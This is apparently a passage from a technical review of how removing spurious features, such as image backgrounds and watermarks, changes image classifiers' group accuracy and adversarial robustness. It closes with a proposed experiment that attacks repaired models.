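The image edit that Wang and Lu tested lowered aligned accuracy by 5 to 8 points. The loss can be much larger when the core feature is hard to recognise. An experiment in *Peel, Don't Whack* used small pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues, such as a coloured border, each matching the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 scored 99.2% on test images with the same skew and 0% in the worst group. Training on images with all four cues randomised raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. A model that relies on the animals alone can reach only about 73% accuracy, so it loses roughly 26 points on the skewed images.

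Removing a spurious feature also helps less when its correlation with the class is moderate. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested mitigation methods on data with the training correlation reversed, where they should help most. On a synthetic digit task, the methods brought no substantial gain until the training correlation passed 85%. At 95%, most of them improved the separation between the classes by about 5 to 10 points.

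### Damage to the core feature

A repair can damage the core feature through entanglement, or by training the model on edited images when some of the edits change the bird but the label stays the same.

*Peel, Don't Whack* measured worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Training on images with randomised backgrounds gave 93.4%, but this fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edited images showed the wrong kind of bird for their label. The watermark still matched the label in 90% of the images, so the network could also use it to fit the wrong labels.

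The paper's linear model explains the limit on wrong edits. If the classes are equally common, the bird outweighs the watermark only if it agrees with the label more often than the watermark does, so the share of wrong edits must be below 10%. Allowing for the rarer class, which made up 21% of the images, lowers the limit to 3%. Randomising the watermark as well raises the limit to 21%.

A repair that doesn't lower accuracy may have done little to reduce the model's reliance on the spurious feature. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports pruning components linked to rulers, plasters and red skin from a skin-lesion classifier. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Only retraining on edited images strongly reduced the model's sensitivity to these features.

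### Why a redundant feature can still help

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can raise the error even if the feature adds no information and removing it leaves the core features intact. They study linear regression with fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assume training picks the minimum-norm solution, which is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

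The example has three core features, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃. The target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. The only training example is *z* = (1, 0, 0), with *y* = 2 and *s* = 1, so it gives no information about the weights for *z*₂ and *z*₃.

- Without *s*, the minimum-norm weights are (2, 0, 0).
- With *s*, the model puts a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its prediction is *z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃, so it acts as if its weights were (2, 2, −2).

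The spurious feature therefore gives *z*₂ the right weight and *z*₃ the wrong one. The table also shows the effect of fixing *s* at 0 or 1 in the trained model without refitting it.

| Input *z* | Target | *s* | Trained with *s* | Retrained without *s* | *s* fixed at 0 | *s* fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the training example | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
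| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The model with *s* is wrong by 4*z*₃, and the model retrained without it by 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃. Comparing the mean squares of these errors, retraining without *s* helps when

E[*z*₂²] + 2E[*z*₂*z*₃] < 3E[*z*₃²]

Removal therefore helps groups that vary mainly in *z*₃ and hurts groups that vary mainly in *z*₂. (The paper's discussion swaps the two features and misprints this condition, but its general theorem gives the result above.)

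According to the theorem, keeping *s* can help if *s* and *y* have a similar relationship in the directions the training data cover and in the directions they don't. Balancing the data so that *s* and *y* are unrelated does not guarantee that removing *s* will help. But if an opponent can set *s* to any value in its range, the model that uses *s* always has a higher worst-case error than the model that doesn't.

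### Lipstick and earrings

Khani and Liang tested the idea on CelebA with small two-layer networks trained on 1,000 photographs to detect lipstick. Only one of the two versions received an extra input indicating whether the person wore earrings. Both received the same pixels, so any earrings stayed visible. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of images | With the earrings input | Without it |
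|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All images | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point but raised average group accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. The aligned images, in the first two rows, make up 68% of the data. If their share fell below about 60%, with the proportions within the aligned images and within the conflicting images unchanged, removal would raise overall accuracy too.

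In a second test, each image held two handwritten digits, which matched 90% of the time. The network had to name the left-hand digit, and the extra input gave the right-hand one. Removing that input lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, even though separate pixels determine the two digits. The difference between the models with and without the extra input shrank as the training set grew, as the theory predicts.

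Khani and Liang recovered much of the lost accuracy. They used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without that input on the original and newly labeled photographs. The new model reached 83.2% accuracy overall and kept 58.7% in the earrings-only group.

### A network that nobody refits

The theorem compares two trained models, so it does not directly predict the effect of editing a fixed one. In the example, setting *s* to 0 leaves a weight of 1 on *z*₁, and the model gets even its training example wrong. Retraining would raise that weight to 2. Setting *s* to its training value of 1 avoids the error on the training example, so the reference point of a projection matters here too.

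A classifier is less sensitive to this than a regression model. If an edit shrinks all the class scores by the same factor, the highest score stays highest. But the model learned the weights of the core features while the spurious one was present, and some of those weights may now be too small.

The effect of removing a spurious feature still depends on the test data, and the same edit can help one group and hurt another. The minimum-norm argument may also apply when a team refits only the last layer. A ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 weights per class, so a few hundred balanced images leave many directions in weight space undetermined. A large pretraining set doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't determine the new layer's weights.

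### Backgrounds that help some classes

A background can be useful for one class and misleading for another. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose segmenter to remove the backgrounds from 50 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then measured the change in each class's accuracy. Many classes lost accuracy, while others improved or barely changed. Some of the losses may come from the blank surroundings rather than the missing context.

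For a photograph of a snowplow, a model trained with full suppression of background evidence gave the correct label 70.4% confidence, while one trained to adjust the suppression to each image gave it 90.4%. For a sewing machine, the model with adjusted suppression gave the correct label 75.8% confidence, compared with 64.7% for a model trained without suppression. Both examples are single pictures chosen as illustrations.

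On CIFAR-10, using the same suppression strength for every image gave 83.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. Accuracy rose to 84.6% with a strength chosen for each class and to 85.9% with one chosen for each image. How useful a background is for classification therefore seems to vary between images of the same class as well as between classes.

A small network predicts the strength for each image. Its training target compares the classifier's confidence in the whole picture with its confidence after noise replaces the object. If hiding the object lowers confidence, the target is close to +1 and the method keeps the background evidence. But hiding the object would usually lower confidence even if the background were irrelevant. The target can therefore identify a background that misleads the model but can't distinguish a helpful background from a neutral one.

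### Several spurious features at once

Li and colleagues found that suppressing one spurious feature often lowers accuracy on images where another spurious feature conflicts with the label. They call this the Whac-A-Mole problem. The table shows their UrbanCars results as the change, in percentage points, from each model's accuracy on the skewed distribution. "Balanced subset" means training the whole network on equally sized groups.

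| Repair | Labels used | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Balanced subset | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced subset | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DFR | background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
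| DFR | object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Every repair that used labels for one feature widened the gap for the other, but each also raised accuracy by about 2 to 28 points on the images where both features conflict.

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains this combination by noting that a spurious feature sometimes happens to support the correct class, and removing it removes that support. Suppose the car adds 2 to the correct class's score, and the background and the object add 3 and 2.5 when they agree with the car or subtract the same amounts when they conflict with it. If only the object conflicts, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the model is right. Removing the background's contribution lowers the total to −0.5, which makes the model wrong, although the object's influence hasn't changed. If both conflict, the same removal raises the total from −3.5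 to −0.5. In the paper's linear model, worst-group accuracy never falls as edits cover more features, and the model classifies every group correctly once the core feature outweighs all the remaining spurious ones combined.

A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that the model relies more on the other feature. But if the model is refitted, that reliance can grow too. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, a model gives one core feature and two spurious features a weight of 2/3 each. Removing one spurious feature and refitting the model raises the other's weight to 1. *MiMu* (2025) reports a matching pattern in trained networks, which relied less on the background when a watermark also predicted the label.

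The results on watermarked Waterbirds photographs are consistent with the lost-support account. Randomising only the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicted. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when the backgrounds were randomised, to 85.8% when the watermark was, and to 98.2% when both were.

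### Whether the place of the edit matters

Evidence that image edits strengthen other cues is weaker on natural photographs. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They built a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a similar translucent watermark to every validation picture. The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points.

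They then retrained the last layer on images with altered textures or new backgrounds. Adding the watermark now raised carton accuracy by 36 points, compared with 30 after standard last-layer training. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy from the watermark hardly changed, at 25.9 and 25.0 points compared with 25.4 after standard training.

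Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of image edit. Another layer estimates which kind of edit a new image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method requires knowing every spurious feature in advance.

For retrained models, how much of the network is retrained seems to matter, as well as where the edit is made. DFR, which refits only the last layer, widened the gap for the untargeted feature far less than retraining the whole network on a balanced subset did. But DFR also reduced the effect of the targeted feature less, which explains part of the difference.

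*ShortcutProbe* (2025) works on the representation. It looks for features shared by images of different classes that the model gives the same label, then retrains the classifier not to use them. In the tests reported in *Peel, Don't Whack*, it raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 88.5%. Training on edited images did better than this when the edits were exact (94.1%) but worse when a generative model made them (72.0%).

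Projecting out many features creates a further problem, because each new direction can overlap with a core feature. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) trained networks on synthetic pictures of ten kinds of bird, with ten background objects that appeared only with one kind. Projecting out all ten objects with P-ClArC lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, below chance. With VGG16, accuracy declined as they suppressed more objects.

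### Editing only when the feature is present

Bareeva and colleagues reply to this problem by leaving most images alone. Their method, Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC), works as follows:

1. Run the unedited network on the image.
2. Check a condition: the model has predicted a class linked to the spurious feature, a detector has found the feature, or both.
3. If the condition holds, apply P-ClArC for the features concerned and run the later layers again. Otherwise keep the original prediction.

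Conditioning the repair on the class can limit it to that class, as SpuFix does, so suppressing a hurdle's stripes in pictures labelled "horse" doesn't make zebras harder to recognise.

The table shows accuracy on skin lesion images from ISIC2019, first on clean images and then on test images that each have an artificial light reflection added. The edits targeted plasters, skin markings and reflections.

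| Network | Test images | No edit | Always edit | Class condition | Detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18 | reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16 | reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
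| EfficientNet-B0 | reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

The conditions restore most of the accuracy lost on clean images, but this alone is weak evidence, because a condition that never triggered an edit would restore all of it. On images with reflections, which test whether the repair still works, the class condition did best with ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, but with VGG16, editing every image did much better than using any condition.

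Bareeva and colleagues attribute the VGG16 result to conditions that failed to trigger the edit. Editing every image raised accuracy by 36.7 points, while editing only after a detection raised it by 7.5, about a fifth as much. This suggests that the detector found roughly a fifth of the reflections, assuming it was as likely to find them in images the edit could correct as in other images.

A better detector seems possible for some features. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a method for cleaning training data that finds the coloured patches beside skin lesions. It found 83.4% of the images that contained a patch, and 95.5% of the images it flagged did contain one. A detector that found reflections at the same rate would still miss one affected image in six, and by the same reasoning would bring VGG16 to about 51%.

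The class condition failed in a different way in a two-class version of the synthetic bird task, where a green box made the model predict class 1 and the direction for the box overlapped with the real features of class 1. P-ClArC lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. Adding the class condition left accuracy unchanged, because the edit still ran on every clean bird that the model had correctly assigned to class 1. Using the detector raised accuracy on clean images to 97.6%, and accuracy on images with the box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%.

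A condition also cannot improve the edit itself. Neither P-ClArC nor any of its conditional versions removed the effect of the green box in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0.

Backgrounds and hospital stains fit this approach less well because every image has one. A detector could recognise the forest behind the gull, but the forest is harmful only if the bird is a waterbird, which is what the classifier has to predict.

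*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) offers an alternative that needs no detector. It adjusts the concept directions to be orthogonal to one another, then applies the projection to every image. In a test on CelebA, 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others had a timestamp. Compared with the original direction, the adjusted direction made P-ClArC more accurate on images with the timestamp and reduced accuracy less on images without it.

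## What removal does to adversarial robustness

Removing a spurious feature can change how large a perturbation an attacker needs to make a model fail. Whether the model becomes easier or harder to attack depends on the group an image belongs to, the size of the spurious feature and how the attacker's budget is defined.

### The distance to the boundary

Take an image with two values, 1 for the core feature and 1 for the spurious feature, and let the attacker change both directly. A linear classifier with weights (1, 1) gives it a score of 2, where a positive score means "waterbird". To change the label, the attacker has to bring the score down to 0. Under the L2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the change, the smallest change that does this is

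distance = |*w*ᵀ*x*| / ‖*w*‖₂ = 2 / √2 = 1.41

Removing the spurious feature changes the weights to (1, 0). The aligned image's score and its distance from the boundary both fall to 1. A conflicting image, (1, −1), starts with a score of 0, so it lies on the boundary, and the removal increases its distance to 1. Removal can therefore lower robustness on aligned images and raise it on conflicting ones.

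Two other common norms are L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and L∞, which counts only the largest one, so an L∞ attacker can change every value by the full budget. The distance is the score divided by the largest absolute weight for L1, and by the sum of the absolute weights for L∞.

| Norm | Aligned: before | After | Conflicting: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
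| L2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L∞ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under L∞, removing the spurious feature does not reduce adversarial robustness here. The feature added 1 to the score, but the attacker could push it down without increasing the perturbation's L∞ norm.

Removal lowers the average L2 distance if more than 71% of the images are aligned. Accuracy at a fixed budget can change more abruptly. If 95% of the images are aligned, removal raises accuracy under attack from 95% to 100% at an L2 budget of 0.9, but lowers it from 95% to 0% at a budget of 1.2.

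The size of the feature matters too. Suppose the spurious value is only 0.1 and its weight is 10, as might happen with a faint texture left by a scanner. An aligned image still scores 2, but its L2 distance is only 2 / √101 = 0.2. Removing the feature raises the distance to 1, so aligned images become more robust as well. If both weights are 1, removal lowers the distance on aligned images only when the spurious value is above 0.41.

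Researchers call a feature non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates. A core feature can be non-robust, and a spurious one, such as a forest, can be hard to perturb. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) trained toy networks on artificial data with 70 non-robust features. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly 70 features at every level of sparsity tested, even where an ordinary network kept them all. This kind of training selects features by how easily an attacker can change them, not by whether they make the label true.

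Delzer and Bender provide some indirect evidence for the margin example. They found that repaired models were less confident and sometimes less accurate on the majority groups, but they didn't attack the models, and confidence is a poor substitute for distance. In the scanner example, an aligned image's score falls from 2 to 1 while its distance rises fivefold.

### Why adversarial training can favour the background

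If a large spurious feature increases the distance to the boundary, a model trained to resist attacks has a reason to use it. Adversarial training attacks each training image as the model learns and trains the model on the attacked version. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out its effect on a linear regression in which only the core features determine the target. For normally distributed data, the average squared error under attack is

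*L* = *c*₂*σ*² + (*c*₁*σ* + *ε*‖*θ*‖\*)²

Here *σ*² is the ordinary mean squared error, *ε* is the attacker's budget, and *θ* is the vector of weights, with *c*₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and *c*₂ = 1 − *c*₁². The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, ‖*θ*‖\*, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure that size.

Compare two sets of weights that both give the aligned image (1, 1) a score of 1.

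| Attack | Size of the weights | Core only: (1, 0) | Both features: (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | length of the weight vector | 1 | 0.71 |
| L∞ | sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Spreading the weight over both features reduces the penalty for L1 and L2 attacks but not for L∞ attacks. Relying on the spurious feature can reduce the L∞ penalty too if that feature has a larger scale. If its value is 3 instead of 1, a weight of ⅓ on that feature alone gives the same score, and the sum of the weights, which determines the L∞ penalty, falls to ⅓. Consistent with this, Moayeri and colleagues found that L1 and L2 training increased reliance on spurious features in general, while L∞ training did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

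They also describe this as a game. If the model uses only the core features, an L1 or L2 attacker uses its whole budget to perturb them, which makes the untouched spurious features more useful to the model. If the model uses only the spurious features, the reverse happens. At equilibrium the model uses both, and a larger budget makes it rely more on the spurious ones. In simulations, breaking the correlation after training consistently harmed models that used all the features more than models restricted to the core features.

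The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which suits a background better than a stain. Moayeri and colleagues tested it on images by comparing 20 ResNets that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, each with an ordinary network of the same design. Ten of the 20 had been trained with L2 attacks and ten with L∞ attacks. For Waterbirds, they fitted a new final layer to the skewed training data and left the other layers fixed.

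| Test | L2-trained models with a larger gap than the ordinary model | L∞-trained models with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: backgrounds from the same class versus random ones | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds: aligned versus conflicting images | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds cost an ordinary ResNet-50 9.7% of its accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9%.

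These models are also less accurate in general, which could explain part of the difference. The ResNet-50 just mentioned reached 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary network. Moayeri and colleagues checked this with two more test sets. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions but keeps the usual backgrounds, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, it fell further. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the objects' rotation, so we can't attribute all of the extra loss to backgrounds.

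The results for L∞ adversarial training are mixed, and some models trained this way relied on backgrounds less than ordinary models did. Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain this.

### When a spurious feature helps under attack

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a spurious feature in the data affects accuracy under attack. They gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a red tint and most images in the other five a green tint, then trained ResNet-18s with standard training. The stronger the correlation between tint and class, the higher the accuracy under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. Using brightness instead of colour gave the same pattern.

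The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, so an attacker with that budget could remove only about an eighth of the tint. The tint therefore corresponds to the large spurious feature in the margin example.

Backgrounds had a similar effect. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned models on ImageNet-9 images with either same-class or random backgrounds, then attacked each model on test images with the same type of background it was fine-tuned on. Same-class backgrounds raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack.

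The test images in these experiments had the same correlation as the training images. With the strongest tint, the cue pointed to the correct label in 95% of them, so the results mostly describe such images. The experiments also compare models trained on different data, so they don't measure the effect of removing a cue from a trained model. They do make it plausible that removing a large cue would lower the model's accuracy under attack on skewed data.

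### When L∞ attacks favour the core feature

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), Wang, Pan and Wang look for conditions under which the trade-off disappears. They describe the data by the strength of the spurious correlation and by the separability of each feature, meaning how far apart its values for the two classes lie relative to the noise. They then simplify adversarial training to two stages:

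1. Fit a linear classifier to clean data.
2. Use its weights to perturb every training example once, and fit a new classifier to the perturbed data.

To see what the perturbations did, they compare the two classifiers on clean test data with equal groups.

When the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature, both L2 and L∞ perturbations can lower accuracy on the balanced test. But L∞ perturbations can raise that accuracy when the correlation is moderate, or when it is strong and the core feature is more separable.

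The intuition for the second condition is that an L∞ attack can shift every feature by the same amount, which removes a larger share of a weak feature than of a strong one. If the core feature averages 3 and the spurious feature averages 1, a shift of 0.1 removes about 3% of the core feature's strength and 10% of the spurious feature's. This pushes the new classifier to rely more on the core feature.

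This could explain the L∞-trained networks that relied less on backgrounds than ordinary ones, which the earlier theory left unexplained, but nobody has confirmed it on those networks. Wang and colleagues tested linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, because separability is hard to measure in real images. Attacking at every training step, as in standard adversarial training, gave results matching those of the two-stage version.

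### Can both kinds of robustness improve together?

Some reported gains in "robustness" concern only one of the two kinds. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Higher rates generally made networks rely more on core features and do better on test data that lacked the spurious correlation. A footnote limits "robustness" to spurious correlations, so the result does not concern adversarial attacks.

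The high learning rates also made networks more compressible, meaning that a small part of the weights is enough to preserve most of their performance. In another paper from the same group, *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues show that compressibility can make a network easier to attack. If one direction in a layer has a much larger singular value than the rest, the layer amplifies any perturbation along it. They found this weakness whether the compressibility came from the network's design, an added penalty or training, and it persisted after adversarial training. A high learning rate might therefore reduce reliance on the background but make the network more vulnerable to adversarial noise, though this is an inference from two separate sets of experiments.

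Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, come closer to improving both. They start from a form of adversarial training that also uses inverse adversarial examples, images with small changes that make the model more confident in the right label. They found that much of the extra confidence came from the background. Their method, Debiased High-Confidence Adversarial Training (DHAT), works as follows:

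1. Make an inverse adversarial example and compute its class scores.
2. Keep only the parts of it that count as background, and compute the scores for those alone.
3. Subtract the background scores from the full scores.
4. Train the model to give ordinary adversarial examples scores close to the result.

Another loss term makes the full scores harder to predict from the background scores. The table compares DHAT with UIAT, the earlier method it modifies. The evaluation uses AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with L∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

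| Method | ImageNet: clean | Under attack | CIFAR-10: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 62.6% | 40.2% | 82.9% | 52.2% |
| DHAT | 65.9% | 41.7% | 84.0% | 53.1% |

Discouraging the use of backgrounds during adversarial training came with slightly better accuracy under attack. The evidence that the model relied less on spurious features is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report less attention to the background, but they define background as the regions with low values in the model's own attention map, so a forest that the model relies on could count as foreground. They also measure spurious reliance by the gap between training and test accuracy under attack, but a model can produce such a gap by memorising noise. They report no worst-group accuracy. Their method also penalises every background, which Luo and colleagues found to be wrong for some classes.

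A model can become more accurate on corrupted images and still depend on a spurious feature. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained networks on five sets of medical images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from almost zero to between 57% and 74%. On four of the five sets, accuracy also improved on images with blur, noise or changed contrast. On a set of tissue images, it rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on the corrupted images but fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on clean ones. Corrupting the images doesn't break any correlation between hospital and diagnosis, so the models may still use signs of the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

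### Spurious features as an attack surface

An attacker who is allowed to make visible changes to an image can use a spurious feature instead of faint noise. If a bird feeder alone can make a classifier output "hummingbird", anyone who can put a feeder in the picture can influence the predicted label. This resembles a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger in the training data and later uses it to control the model's output, except that nobody has tampered with the data.

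In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. The remaining patterns changed models' predictions predictably, were more targeted than general image corruptions, and worked across different network architectures. Mandal and colleagues conclude that dataset audits should treat spurious features as a possible means of attack as well as a source of bias.

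The transfer between designs means that an attacker may not need access to the model under attack, only knowledge of the kind of data it learned from. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detection methods cannot tell planted triggers from natural features without strong assumptions about the data. It gives a tennis ball as an example of a natural trigger in ImageNet.

Removing a spurious feature protects against attacks that exploit it, provided the removal works. If a model no longer responds to feeders, an attacker can't change its prediction by adding one to the image. The protection covers only features that someone has found, and accuracy under small perturbations doesn't measure it. A single robustness score could therefore get worse even though the easiest attack in practice no longer works.

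### What an attacker can do about each edit

Most of what follows is inferred from how the edits work. The table gives the L2 distance to the decision boundary in the earlier two-value example, where the weights are (1, 1) before any edit.

| Edit | Where the attacker acts | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | on the input | 1.41 | 0 |
| Image edit: set the spurious value to 0 | before the edit | 1 | 1 |
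| Image edit: set the spurious value to 0 | after the edit | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Projection along the exact spurious direction | before the edit | 1 | 1 |
| LEACE, fitted to data with 90% aligned images | before the edit | 0.16 | 1.41 |

An image edit leaves the classifier's weight on the spurious feature unchanged. If the attacker alters photographs before a team receives and edits them, a perfect edit removes any change to the spurious value. If the attacker can change the edited image, they can also use the spurious feature to reach the decision boundary, and the distance to it falls to 0.71. Attacking the classifier alone on a set of edited photographs would measure only the second case.

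Training on edited images removes this weakness only if the loss on those images depends on the spurious feature's weight. If the feature's value is always 0 in training, the loss doesn't depend on the weight, which stays at 1 unless a general penalty shrinks it. If the value varies at random, as when a program pastes birds onto random backgrounds, training pushes the weight towards 0.

Masking a photograph also removes many pixels that an attacker could otherwise use, an advantage that the example leaves out. Rothberg et al. (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, attacked only the background pixels of CIFAR-10 images and lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 59.3%. A perfect mask would block that attack. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) found that ResNet-18s trained on segmented objects resisted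 attacks better than ones trained on full images, and that removing the perturbations from the background helped further.

Those gains depend on a correct mask. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calls the benefit of removing the background an upper bound, because it depends on reliable detection of the object. An attacker can target the segmenter instead of the classifier. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) attacked a small, ordinarily trained segmenter and lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 93.1% to 0.9%. Under the strongest of three attacks, an adversarially trained version still labelled 80.8% of all pixels correctly, but only 63.9% of non-background pixels. If such an attack made the segmenter mistake the gull for background, the edit would delete the bird that the classifier has to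 recognise.

A generator adds a similar risk. A diffusion model that removes the forest may also remove some of the attacker's noise, but an attacker who knows the generator can search for a perturbation that survives the edit or makes the generator change the bird.

A projection adds no new network for an attacker to fool. An orthogonal projection such as P-ClArC also can't amplify an attack, because a perturbation moves the edited representation no farther than it moves the original representation *h*. But the projection blocks movement along only one direction. The layers before it stay the same, so an attacker can still change pixels to alter the core values in *h*. Those pixels may lie in the forest, because in late layers information from the background has spread to the bird's locations.

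LEACE can do worse because it uses one direction to decide how far to move a representation and moves it along another. In the earlier example with 90% aligned images, it replaced the bird value *c* with *c* − 0.8*b*, where *b* is the background value. A unit change in the representation can now move the score by up to 1.28. An aligned image scores only 0.2, so its distance to the decision boundary falls to 0.2 / 1.28 = 0.16. Fitting LEACE to balanced data avoids this. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that linear methods leave nonlinear traces, which an attacker may also be able to exploit at an early layer.

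Edits that run only when a detector finds the spurious feature give an attacker one more target. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) used small pixel changes to switch a model's concept scores off or on, including scores for bird features. An attacker might do the same to the detector in R-ClArC, so that it misses a visible watermark and the edit doesn't run.

### The missing experiment

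There seems to be no published study that attacks the same pretrained model before and after both an image edit and a representation edit. The experiment would not need new methods. A suitable version could use Waterbirds, where exact masks exist, and proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune one ordinary network on the skewed data, and fit a final layer to one adversarially trained network.
2. Make several versions of each: no edit, background replacement at test time, a projection at test time, further training on edited images, and further training with a penalty such as RR-ClArC's.
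3. Add controls with a mask of the same size in a random place, a random direction, and the same amount of further training without any edit.
4. Attack each version with full knowledge of its edit, under both L2 and L∞ budgets.
5. Report the results separately for the four groups.

Step 4 is the hardest for image edits. Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the output back to the pixels, and a mask with hard edges can block that gradient. The attack then fails, and the model looks robust when it isn't. The attacker should replace the hard mask with a smooth approximation, and average the gradient over several runs if the edit is random. Attacks that need no gradient, and perturbations made for the unedited model, would also help reveal false robustness. Repeating the test with exact masks that the attacker can't influence would separate the benefit of hiding the background from the weakness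 of the segmenter.

The perturbation budgets need to be small enough to show a difference between models. Mouton and colleagues found that their ordinary networks kept at most 0.04% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, so an unedited model and its repaired versions could all score zero there. Measuring the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction for each image would be more informative. Using only images that every version classifies correctly would keep changes in ordinary accuracy from distorting the comparison.

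When the background is large and easily visible, a successful repair should, by the margin example, shorten this distance for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and lengthen it for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The shortening should be smaller under L∞ than under L2. If the distance shrinks in all four groups, the edit has probably damaged the core feature or given the attacker a new component to fool.
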